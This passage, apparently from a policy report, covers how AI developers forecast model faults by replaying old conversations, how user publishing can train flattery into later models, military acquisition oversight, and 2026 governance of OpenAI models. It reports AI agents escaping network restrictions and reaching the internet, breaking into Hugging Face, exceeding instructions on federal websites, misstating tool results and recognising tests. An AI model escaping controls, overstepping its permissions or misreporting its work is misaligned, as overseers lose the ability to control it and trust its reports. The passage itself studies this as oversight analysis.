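3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has seen before.
4. Have another AI model grade each reply for a fixed list of faults. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast of how common it will be after release.
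5. After release, grade the new model's real conversations in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

Suppose someone asked the old model for help with an angry letter to a neighbor. The researchers keep the request, delete the old model's answer and let the new model write its own. If 20 of 100,000 replies produced this way contain threats or abuse, they forecast the same rate for the new model.

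The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from ChatGPT users who allowed OpenAI to use their data, and the researchers removed identifying details. They left out business customers and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 faults, from hateful content to false claims of having finished a task.

They compared their forecasts with two simpler methods. The first was to use OpenAI's existing tests of new models on "challenging prompts", real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. These tests covered nine of the 20 faults. The second was to assume that each fault would stay as common as it had been with the previous model.

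### What the forecasts got right

Among the faults that both methods covered, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted whether the fault would become more or less common in 12 of these cases (92 percent), and challenging prompts did so in 7 (54 percent).

Part of that gap comes from one fault, support for extremism. The challenging prompts did not produce it in any of the four models, so they predicted no change and counted as wrong three times. Without extremism, the simulation is right nine times out of ten and the challenging prompts seven. If small changes count, the simulation's lead also narrows, to 20 correct out of 27 against 16.

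Predicting how common a fault will be is harder. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in faults per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing results from tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
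| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, GPT-5.4 lied about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the simulation predicted this increase almost exactly. But the simulation missed a similar rise in replies that encouraged emotional dependence, one of the harms that had worried people about GPT-4o.

Across all 20 faults, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. It came closer to the real rate for 11 faults and did worse for nine. When a fault's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer for eight of 11 faults. When the rate changed less, it was closer for only three of nine, because the old rate was already a good guide. So the simulation helps most with faults whose rates change substantially between models, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which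 faults those will be.

The researchers revised these forecasts after GPT-5.4 came out to make the simulation more realistic, without looking at the real results. Anyone deciding whether to release the model would have had only the first set, registered before release, which showed no clear advantage over either simpler method. The researchers also corrected two errors after seeing the results. Both corrections made their own method look less good by comparison, which is some reason to trust their account.

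### Why the simulation missed calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a fault that first appeared in GPT-5.1, the model uses its web browser to do a calculation but behaves as though it had searched for something. The researchers later applied their method to GPT-5.1 and concluded that the method would have exposed the fault before release. But for GPT-5.4 they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Using GPT-5.2's rate as the prediction would have been off by a factor of about three.

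An error like this could have arisen because people asked GPT-5.4 for different things than they had asked GPT-5.2, or because the simulation differed from the real ChatGPT. To separate the two, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own conversations. It behaved fairly similarly there and in the old conversations. With a perfect copy of the real setting, the largest error for any fault would have been a factor of about 2.5.

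Most of the largest errors therefore came from the setting. The researchers suspect the main cause was their software for generating replies, which differed from ChatGPT's. They have since fixed this. A more lasting difficulty is that a model's tools depend on the outside world. A web search may give different results a month later, and testers would not want to let an untested model send real emails.

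One solution is to have another AI model simulate the tools' responses. The researchers tried this with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code from the time, records of earlier tool responses and read-only access to some services. They then asked a third model to pick the real session from a pair of one real and one simulated. It chose the simulated one 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Without the extra information, the figure was 11.6 percent.

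On this evidence, people's requests to one model were a good guide to their requests to the next, even though the models behaved differently. OpenAI learned this by running the new model and could not have learned it from the old model's record alone.

### How far the result extends

Bengio and colleagues described how models increasingly recognize tests. Replaying real conversations also helps with this problem, because a model is less likely to behave unusually well if it can't tell it is being tested. Asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labeled at least 98.9 percent of standard tests as tests, but only about 5 percent of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

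Forecasts based on older conversations were still useful, but less accurate. The researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent conversations. WildChat's users may also differ from ChatGPT's, so the age of the data may not explain the whole gap. The result is still encouraging for outside auditors, who can use WildChat but can't see OpenAI's private data.

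The rate of a typical fault varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next. During this time, OpenAI was adjusting the models' standing instructions, and people's requests were changing too. Measurements from a model's first week may therefore be a poor guide to how it will behave in its tenth.

Simulating conversations, like any small trial, misses most rare faults. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a developer that simulates one million has less than a 10 percent chance of seeing it. The search of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehavior, but it could rule out only kinds that occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies.

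The study also covers a series of fairly similar models, with no step as large as the one from GPT-5.6 to Astra. Williams and colleagues warn against taking it as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

### When users train the next model by accident

Developers do not always choose what a new model learns from an old one. People publish text written with AI, and developers later collect it from the web as training data. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) says that GPT-3.5's training data included text produced with GPT-3.

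People keep and publish only the model answers they like. Corrêa and colleagues proved that training on these answers is equivalent to a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If a kept answer gets a reward of 1 and a discarded one gets 0, the discarded answers have no effect, and the model learns to produce more of what people kept. The users have in effect set the model's goal without knowing it and without the developer's approval.

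The effect can be large. The researchers gave a small model three kinds of planning puzzles, such as rearranging stacks of blocks, with 1,000 puzzles of each kind. A checker kept the correct solutions, and the researchers trained the next version on them, then had it try the same puzzles. After five rounds, the model solved about three times as many puzzles as the original for two of the kinds and five times as many for the third. It also found longer solutions than the original had, so it had learned more than how to format its answers.

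In this experiment the checker rewarded the right thing. Users may not. Suppose that one in ten of a model's answers flatters the user, and that people publish 60 percent of the flattering answers but only 40 percent of the others. If each new model copies the mix of answers in its training data, the odds of flattery grow by a factor of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 with each version. They start at 1 to 9. After five versions they are

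1.5⁵ / 9 ≈ 0.84,

which means that 46 percent of answers flatter the user. After ten versions the figure is 86 percent, though nobody ever decided to build a flattering model.

This is a simplified example, and Corrêa and colleagues did not measure any loss of safety, though they argued that such hidden rewards could work against a model's safety training. Developers also filter their data, mix it with other text and train models further, any of which might weaken or reverse the effect.

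GPT-4o had learned from users' approval in a similar way, through thumbs-up ratings, but OpenAI had chosen that signal and could remove it. When the signal comes from what millions of people decided to publish, the developer may not know it is there. Frequent releases could make this worse, because each one adds more text from the latest model to the web.

### How much of the old record still applies

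To judge how much a product has changed, it is more useful to ask how much else depends on the changed part than to count the changed parts. In the F-35, a great deal depended on the processor. The ATACMS rocket motor and the CE-II interceptor showed that the number of changed parts is a poor guide.

It is especially hard to judge in advance how much a new AI model will differ from the last, because training can change many behaviors at once. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 came out about three months apart and had similar names, yet 11 of the 20 faults became at least 1.5 times more or less common. But AI developers can measure the difference far more cheaply than aircraft builders can, by giving both models the same 100,000 conversations and counting how many faults have become more or less common. The Air Force had to build an RQ-4B to learn how it differed from the RQ-4A.

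If few faults have changed, the old model's record is a reasonable guide to the new one. If many have changed, the old conversations are still useful as tests, but the old failure rates are no longer a good guide. If the new model can do something its predecessor could not, there may be no relevant conversations to replay. When the email assistant described earlier starts paying bills, replaying its old emails can't show whether it will send money to the wrong person, because none of them involved a payment.

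The Predator B suggests how to handle a change of that size. Its managers used what they had learned from the first Predator, but they also built prototypes and gave the new aircraft its own schedule, even though this delayed it by years. The company with the email assistant could similarly test payments with imaginary money, then let a few customers use the assistant to pay small bills, even if it has handled their email well.

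## Who decides whether the next version goes ahead

Testing the email assistant with imaginary money protects its users only if a bad result can delay the launch. The fifth premise behind iterative deployment is that the developer will hold back the next version when the evidence is bad. Somebody needs the power to stop that version and a reason to do so. The Pentagon has public auditors, written rules and an independent test office, yet its programs have often gone ahead despite bad evidence. AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether to go ahead.

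### Three knowledge points

After the Pentagon issued its new acquisition policy in May 2003, GAO compared it with how successful companies developed products. Its auditors had visited firms such as Toyota, 3M and Boeing's airliner division. Before committing a large sum to any stage, these companies required specific evidence that it would work. GAO called these moments knowledge points. The last column of the table applies them to the invented drone.

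| Commitment | What the developer must know | Typical evidence | For the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the program | The technology works, and the time and money are sufficient | A demonstration in the intended environment and a preliminary design | The radio keeps working while someone jams it |
| Building versions for testing | The design is stable and performs as required | A working prototype and 90 percent of the engineering drawings | A prototype flies for the full two hours |
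| Starting production | The factory can make a reliable product on time and at the planned cost | Key manufacturing processes under statistical control | Wing hinges vary only within predictable limits and survive the landings |

GAO counted a rule as an effective control only if it set a measurable criterion and decision makers had to consider it. The Pentagon's policy endorsed the idea behind all three knowledge points but lacked sufficient controls at any of them. For example, it suggested checking what share of the drawings engineers had finished but didn't require any particular share. It also called for "no significant manufacturing risks" at the start of early production but did not define a significant risk. GAO listed seven controls that companies used before starting production. The policy contained only the decision review, and it did not require anyone to bring the evidence to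 that review.

The companies also required proof that manufacturing processes were under control before production began, while the Pentagon's policy did not require it until full-rate production. GAO warned that early production could last several years, so a factory might build a significant number of weapons before its processes were under control.

GAO recommended firm criteria at each decision point. Under its proposal, officials could go ahead without meeting them but would have to justify the decision in writing, both in the program's records and in a report to Congress. The department replied that its existing framework had the necessary controls. It agreed to record its reasons internally but saw no need to report them to anyone outside the department.

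If the department feared that fixed numbers would replace judgment, its worry was reasonable, since engineers can finish 90 percent of their drawings and still have to redo them. But relying on judgment worked badly, and most programs skipped even the first review.

Disclosure also may not have been enough to stop programs from starting too early. From 2003 to 2006, Congress already required annual reports on any major program that entered development with an immature key technology. In the first report, the department listed two such programs and gave its reasons for letting them proceed. GAO later found immature technologies in most of the programs it could check, but it applied a stricter standard and covered a slightly different period, so the two findings are not strictly comparable.

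### A foot in the door

In theory, buying in steps makes it easier to stop, because each step has its own decision to proceed. But RAND saw a risk that it could make stopping harder. Its 2006 study covered a satellite for watching other objects in space, a system for detecting attacks on satellites, the GPS III navigation satellites, a space-based radar and a missile interceptor.

RAND raised the possibility that the attack-detection system was a "foot in the door", a tactic in which a program's supporters win approval for a modest first version, then use its existence to argue for buying the expensive remainder. RAND also asked whether GPS III's cautious plan was a foot in the door or "prudent incrementalism". Managers can describe both kinds of program in the same words at the start.

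Cost analysts made the tactic easier by concentrating their estimates on the first increment, because nobody had settled the requirements for later ones. Some of the people RAND interviewed feared that the Air Force would commit itself to large programs before it understood the full cost. Most cost analysts were still positive about buying in steps and thought they could revise their estimates as a program developed. All five programs were too new to have produced equipment ready for use, so RAND could not determine whether the fear about costs came true.

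A simple sum shows why such a program can be hard to stop even if everyone behaves sensibly. Suppose a complete system would be worth $8 billion to its buyer but would cost $10 billion. The buyer would lose

$10 billion − $8 billion = $2 billion,

so it should refuse. Now suppose it agrees to a $3 billion first version that is worth little on its own. Once it has spent that money, finishing the system costs another $7 billion and provides $8 billion of value. Continuing is now the better choice by $1 billion, although the buyer still loses $2 billion overall.

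The buyer can protect itself by estimating the whole cost before it begins, but spiral development makes this difficult because the later requirements haven't been set. It can also insist that the first version be worth its price even if no other version follows. The first ATACMS missile met this standard because the Army could use it without the longer-range version that came later.

RAND also found that user feedback was moving later in development, into operational testing, although advocates of spiral development had expected users to help refine the requirements constantly. On programs with several user groups, especially the space radar, early feedback tended to add requirements that sometimes contradicted one another. RAND therefore recommended managing feedback more strictly once a program had settled its initial requirements.

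That made the programs easier to manage, but it weakened the safety benefit of consulting users. By the time operational testing begins, engineers have finished most of the design and the buyer has spent much of the money. Acting on a complaint that might have changed the plan two years earlier would now delay the program, and the people who receive the complaint may be the ones responsible for staying on schedule.

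### Paying for late aircraft

Contracts can also weaken contractors' incentive to perform well. The F-35 program offers its contractors incentive fees for meeting targets such as on-time delivery. GAO reported in September 2025 that contractors could deliver up to 60 days late and still earn part of the on-time fee. All 110 aircraft that Lockheed Martin delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days.

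A 60-day grace period can't explain an average delay of 238 days, much of which came from the unfinished TR-3 computer upgrade. Late delivery isn't always bad for safety either, since a contractor may use the extra time to repair a fault, and a harsher deadline might encourage it to deliver the faulty aircraft on time. But the arrangement shows how a buyer can set a target and still pay a contractor that misses it. The Pentagon created a better incentive when it withheld payments for jets that could not fight, because those payments depended on whether the aircraft worked.

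Program managers who report bad results may lose part of their budget to another program, while someone else may have to deal with a fault that appears five years later. Soldiers and taxpayers bear most of the consequences of such a fault. For this reason, Congress gave part of the job of judging weapons to people who don't manage them.

### The independent test office

Congress created DOT&E in 1983. The president appoints its director with the Senate's consent, and the director reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, not to the officials who run weapons programs. The armed forces carry out the operational tests, but for major programs DOT&E must first approve the plans. It can reject a plan if the test would be too easy or too small.

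By law, a major program can't go beyond low-rate production until its initial operational testing is complete and DOT&E has reported whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for service. This gives the office some power to delay a program, because refusing to approve a test plan can postpone everything that depends on the test.

DOT&E can't cancel a weapon, however, and the secretary may approve full production after an unfavorable report. Officials can also buy a great many weapons before they need the report by continuing to call production "low-rate", as they did with the F-35. The Navy sent submarines to sea with updated sonar before DOT&E had enough data to judge it. GMD's interceptors stayed on duty after DOT&E rejected the program's test plan in December 2024.

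In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and stop using support contractors. He said that an internal review had found redundant and nonessential work that the law did not require, and that the cuts would help weapons reach troops faster and save more than $300 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that the smaller office might not be able to oversee critical programs properly.

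The complaint about speed is partly right, since full operational tests are slow and the Navy's crews benefited from getting sonar early. But the tests of the 2009 sonar found serious faults that quicker checks had missed. The promised saving is also small compared with the cost of what the office examines, at roughly the price of one GMD flight test. Nobody can yet know which faults a smaller office will miss, because some may take years to appear.

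### OpenAI stops its own training

OpenAI has no equivalent of DOT&E. The leaders who accept or reject its internal safety group's recommendations also run the company that profits from a release.

AI developers did stop work several times in 2026. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI immediately paused research in which its strongest models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It resumed the work gradually under tighter controls. For two weeks, it also halted one kind of training on its latest models intended for release. When it described these steps on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold while researchers tried smaller ones and looked for evidence that the model would behave as intended.

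On 7 August, the company had tightened its controls on Astra because it could not rule out critical abilities, as it explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It did not wait for proof that the model had them. This is close to what Miles Brundage had asked for when he objected to putting the burden of proof on people who warn of a danger.

OpenAI's monitoring rules include a similar principle. If an automated system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. Pentagon program managers, by contrast, could usually continue unless someone stopped them. However, OpenAI's rule covers research and testing, and staff may find it easier to pause one experiment than to cancel a product launch.

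On 20 September, an AI agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached the public internet, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The safety case for the run had assumed that the model could not do this and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI stopped the run and later paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further.

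The wider pause became public on 25 September, as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Hours earlier, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. In one case, agents collected freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI resumed work on 1 October and said it expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

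These events are evidence for the fifth premise. A company under strong commercial pressure stopped expensive work because of what it had learned. But most of what it learned came from internal research, and the pauses were short. The events do not show whether OpenAI would stop for a year, or withdraw a profitable model that millions of people were using.

### Safety cases and release reviews

The September incident also shows how a safety case can help. Because OpenAI had written down its assumptions, rather than only making a general promise to be careful, its staff could recognize that the argument had failed even though the agent had done little damage.

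In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the incident, OpenAI said that developers should not continue any training run of this type on a frontier model without structured safety documents. It said it was still working towards full safety cases. By November, OpenAI also required a review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release.

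These reviews resemble GAO's knowledge points, since each comes before a larger commitment, and GAO's test for an effective control applies to them. OpenAI's framework requires the company to have "sufficiently minimized" the risks of a dangerous model before release. Unless someone defines "sufficiently", the phrase has the same weakness as the Pentagon's "no significant manufacturing risks". Measurable criteria are harder to write for AI, because researchers don't agree on how to measure whether a model will behave well in unfamiliar situations. But a company can state in advance which test results would lead it to delay a release.

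In late September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. This is better evidence of restraint than a training pause, since the company had already paid for the model and could have earned money from it. The decision may have been easier because customers could still use the earlier Astra. Outsiders also couldn't check where the bar was, or whether OpenAI would have kept it there if a competitor had just released something better.

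The earlier reviews seem to matter more because of sunk costs. Stopping before a training run saves the cost of the run. Afterward, the developer has already spent that money and would lose revenue by withholding the model, so the financial considerations all favor release. OpenAI held its largest run until smaller ones had produced evidence, which let it decide when stopping would cost the least.

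### Who pays for a pause

OpenAI bore most of the cost of its pauses. It said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored, so monitoring $100 million of such work would cost about another $20 million. A spokesperson said the company would not pass monitoring costs directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Customers may still wait longer for new products, and some of them could be hospitals or network defenders that would have used those products to prevent harm.

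When a developer goes ahead too soon, other people bear the consequences. Hugging Face had to deal with a break-in by models it had not agreed to test, and federal agencies had to investigate what OpenAI's agents had done on their websites. Neither had a say in whether to run those models. A developer that bears the burden of caution but suffers only part of the harm from an accident will tend to be less careful than the public would want, even if its leaders mean well.

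Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause. She argued that developers needed "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or by requirement, rather than a fixed delay. Axios reported her comment in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), but cautioned that nothing guaranteed OpenAI or Anthropic would give themselves that time. It also reported that several senior people had recently left OpenAI, including its heads of safety systems and ethics. Such departures matter because a company that judges its own work needs insiders who are willing to object.

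### When competitors keep going

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, once committed to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. The Next Web reported in November that the organizers of a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" had cited this decision as one of their reasons.

There is a serious argument for such a change. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a safety framework that warned that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe". If the most careful company stops, the others may take its customers and researchers, and the careful company loses the chance to study the most capable models or influence how others use them.

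Since 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has similarly allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AiNews. OpenAI said it would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed.

But every developer can make this argument by pointing to a less careful competitor, so the least careful company ends up influencing everyone's standards. The argument also has little bearing on short pauses. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in the summer and again in September, and it remained one of the leading developers. A year-long pause might be different, but no leading company has tried one.

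A government could solve this problem by making every developer wait, but the Trump administration has sent mixed signals. It asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, and by August it was working on a process for evaluating models before release. Axios reported that companies still didn't know how long a review would take or who would carry it out. In September, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", Condon reported.

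### Outsiders inside the companies

Developers have also begun letting outside researchers examine their work. OpenAI began supporting outside tests with GPT-4, but its terms gave it a good deal of control. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts. Assessors had to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing their work, and results from unreleased models were confidential. OpenAI offered to pay assessors but said payment never depended on what they found.

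METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried a broader review in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR designed the review to be periodic instead of happening before each release. A periodic review makes sense if dangerous events can happen during research, but it means that no launch has to wait for the result.

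In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic had announced a similar plan. Ten days later, OpenAI published its principles for assessors, which give the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, as long as it has an end date.

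Anthropic described its arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* in October. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, introduced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table shows three of the arrangements.

| Assessor and company | Access | Terms for publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto reports |
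| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with limits on what they can see | Apollo can publicly explain the limits of its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with several models and selected internal tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

Apollo is looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). This is directly relevant to the risk that one model will pass a fault to the next.

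*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out Transluce's terms in more detail. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will report publicly which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce is taking no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs. Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's.

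Critics thought OpenAI had fallen well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. Von Arx said conversations with employees help assessors find their blind spots. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet existed for this kind of work, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

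In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but agreed that the program did not meet Altman's pledge. Both judgments seem fair. A six-week pilot can still find problems that OpenAI's own staff missed, and outside reviews have already informed the public. NPR reported that METR's recent assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research had caused concern across the field.

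None of these agreements, as announced, gives an assessor the power to stop a release. DOT&E can't cancel a weapon either, but by law full production can't begin until it has reported. Transluce's limits matter most before a launch. If it found a serious danger in a model that only OpenAI's staff could use, it could not publish the finding. It could tell the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the unredacted report, but the public's protection would then depend on how the committee responded.

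### State laws

Three states have passed laws requiring some of these practices. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must also publish frameworks, but have only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to a summary by The Paypers. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 takes effect at about the same time and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

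When a company publishes a framework, outsiders can compare its behavior with what it wrote. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to cover both California's law and the European Union's AI Act. The framework applies to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally, where the danger is that a model escapes oversight. But OpenAI still writes most of the standards it has to meet.

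These state laws do not require a developer to get an official's permission before a release. The developer still decides whether to go ahead, using evidence it has largely gathered itself, though a state may investigate or fine it afterwards. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers. Delaying a major model could easily cost more. Bad publicity, lawsuits or the loss of government customers may worry a developer more than the fine.

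The Illinois audits may prove the most useful of these rules, because they will require developers to let someone else examine the evidence every year. But OpenAI now releases models so often that an annual audit could come long after a model has been replaced.
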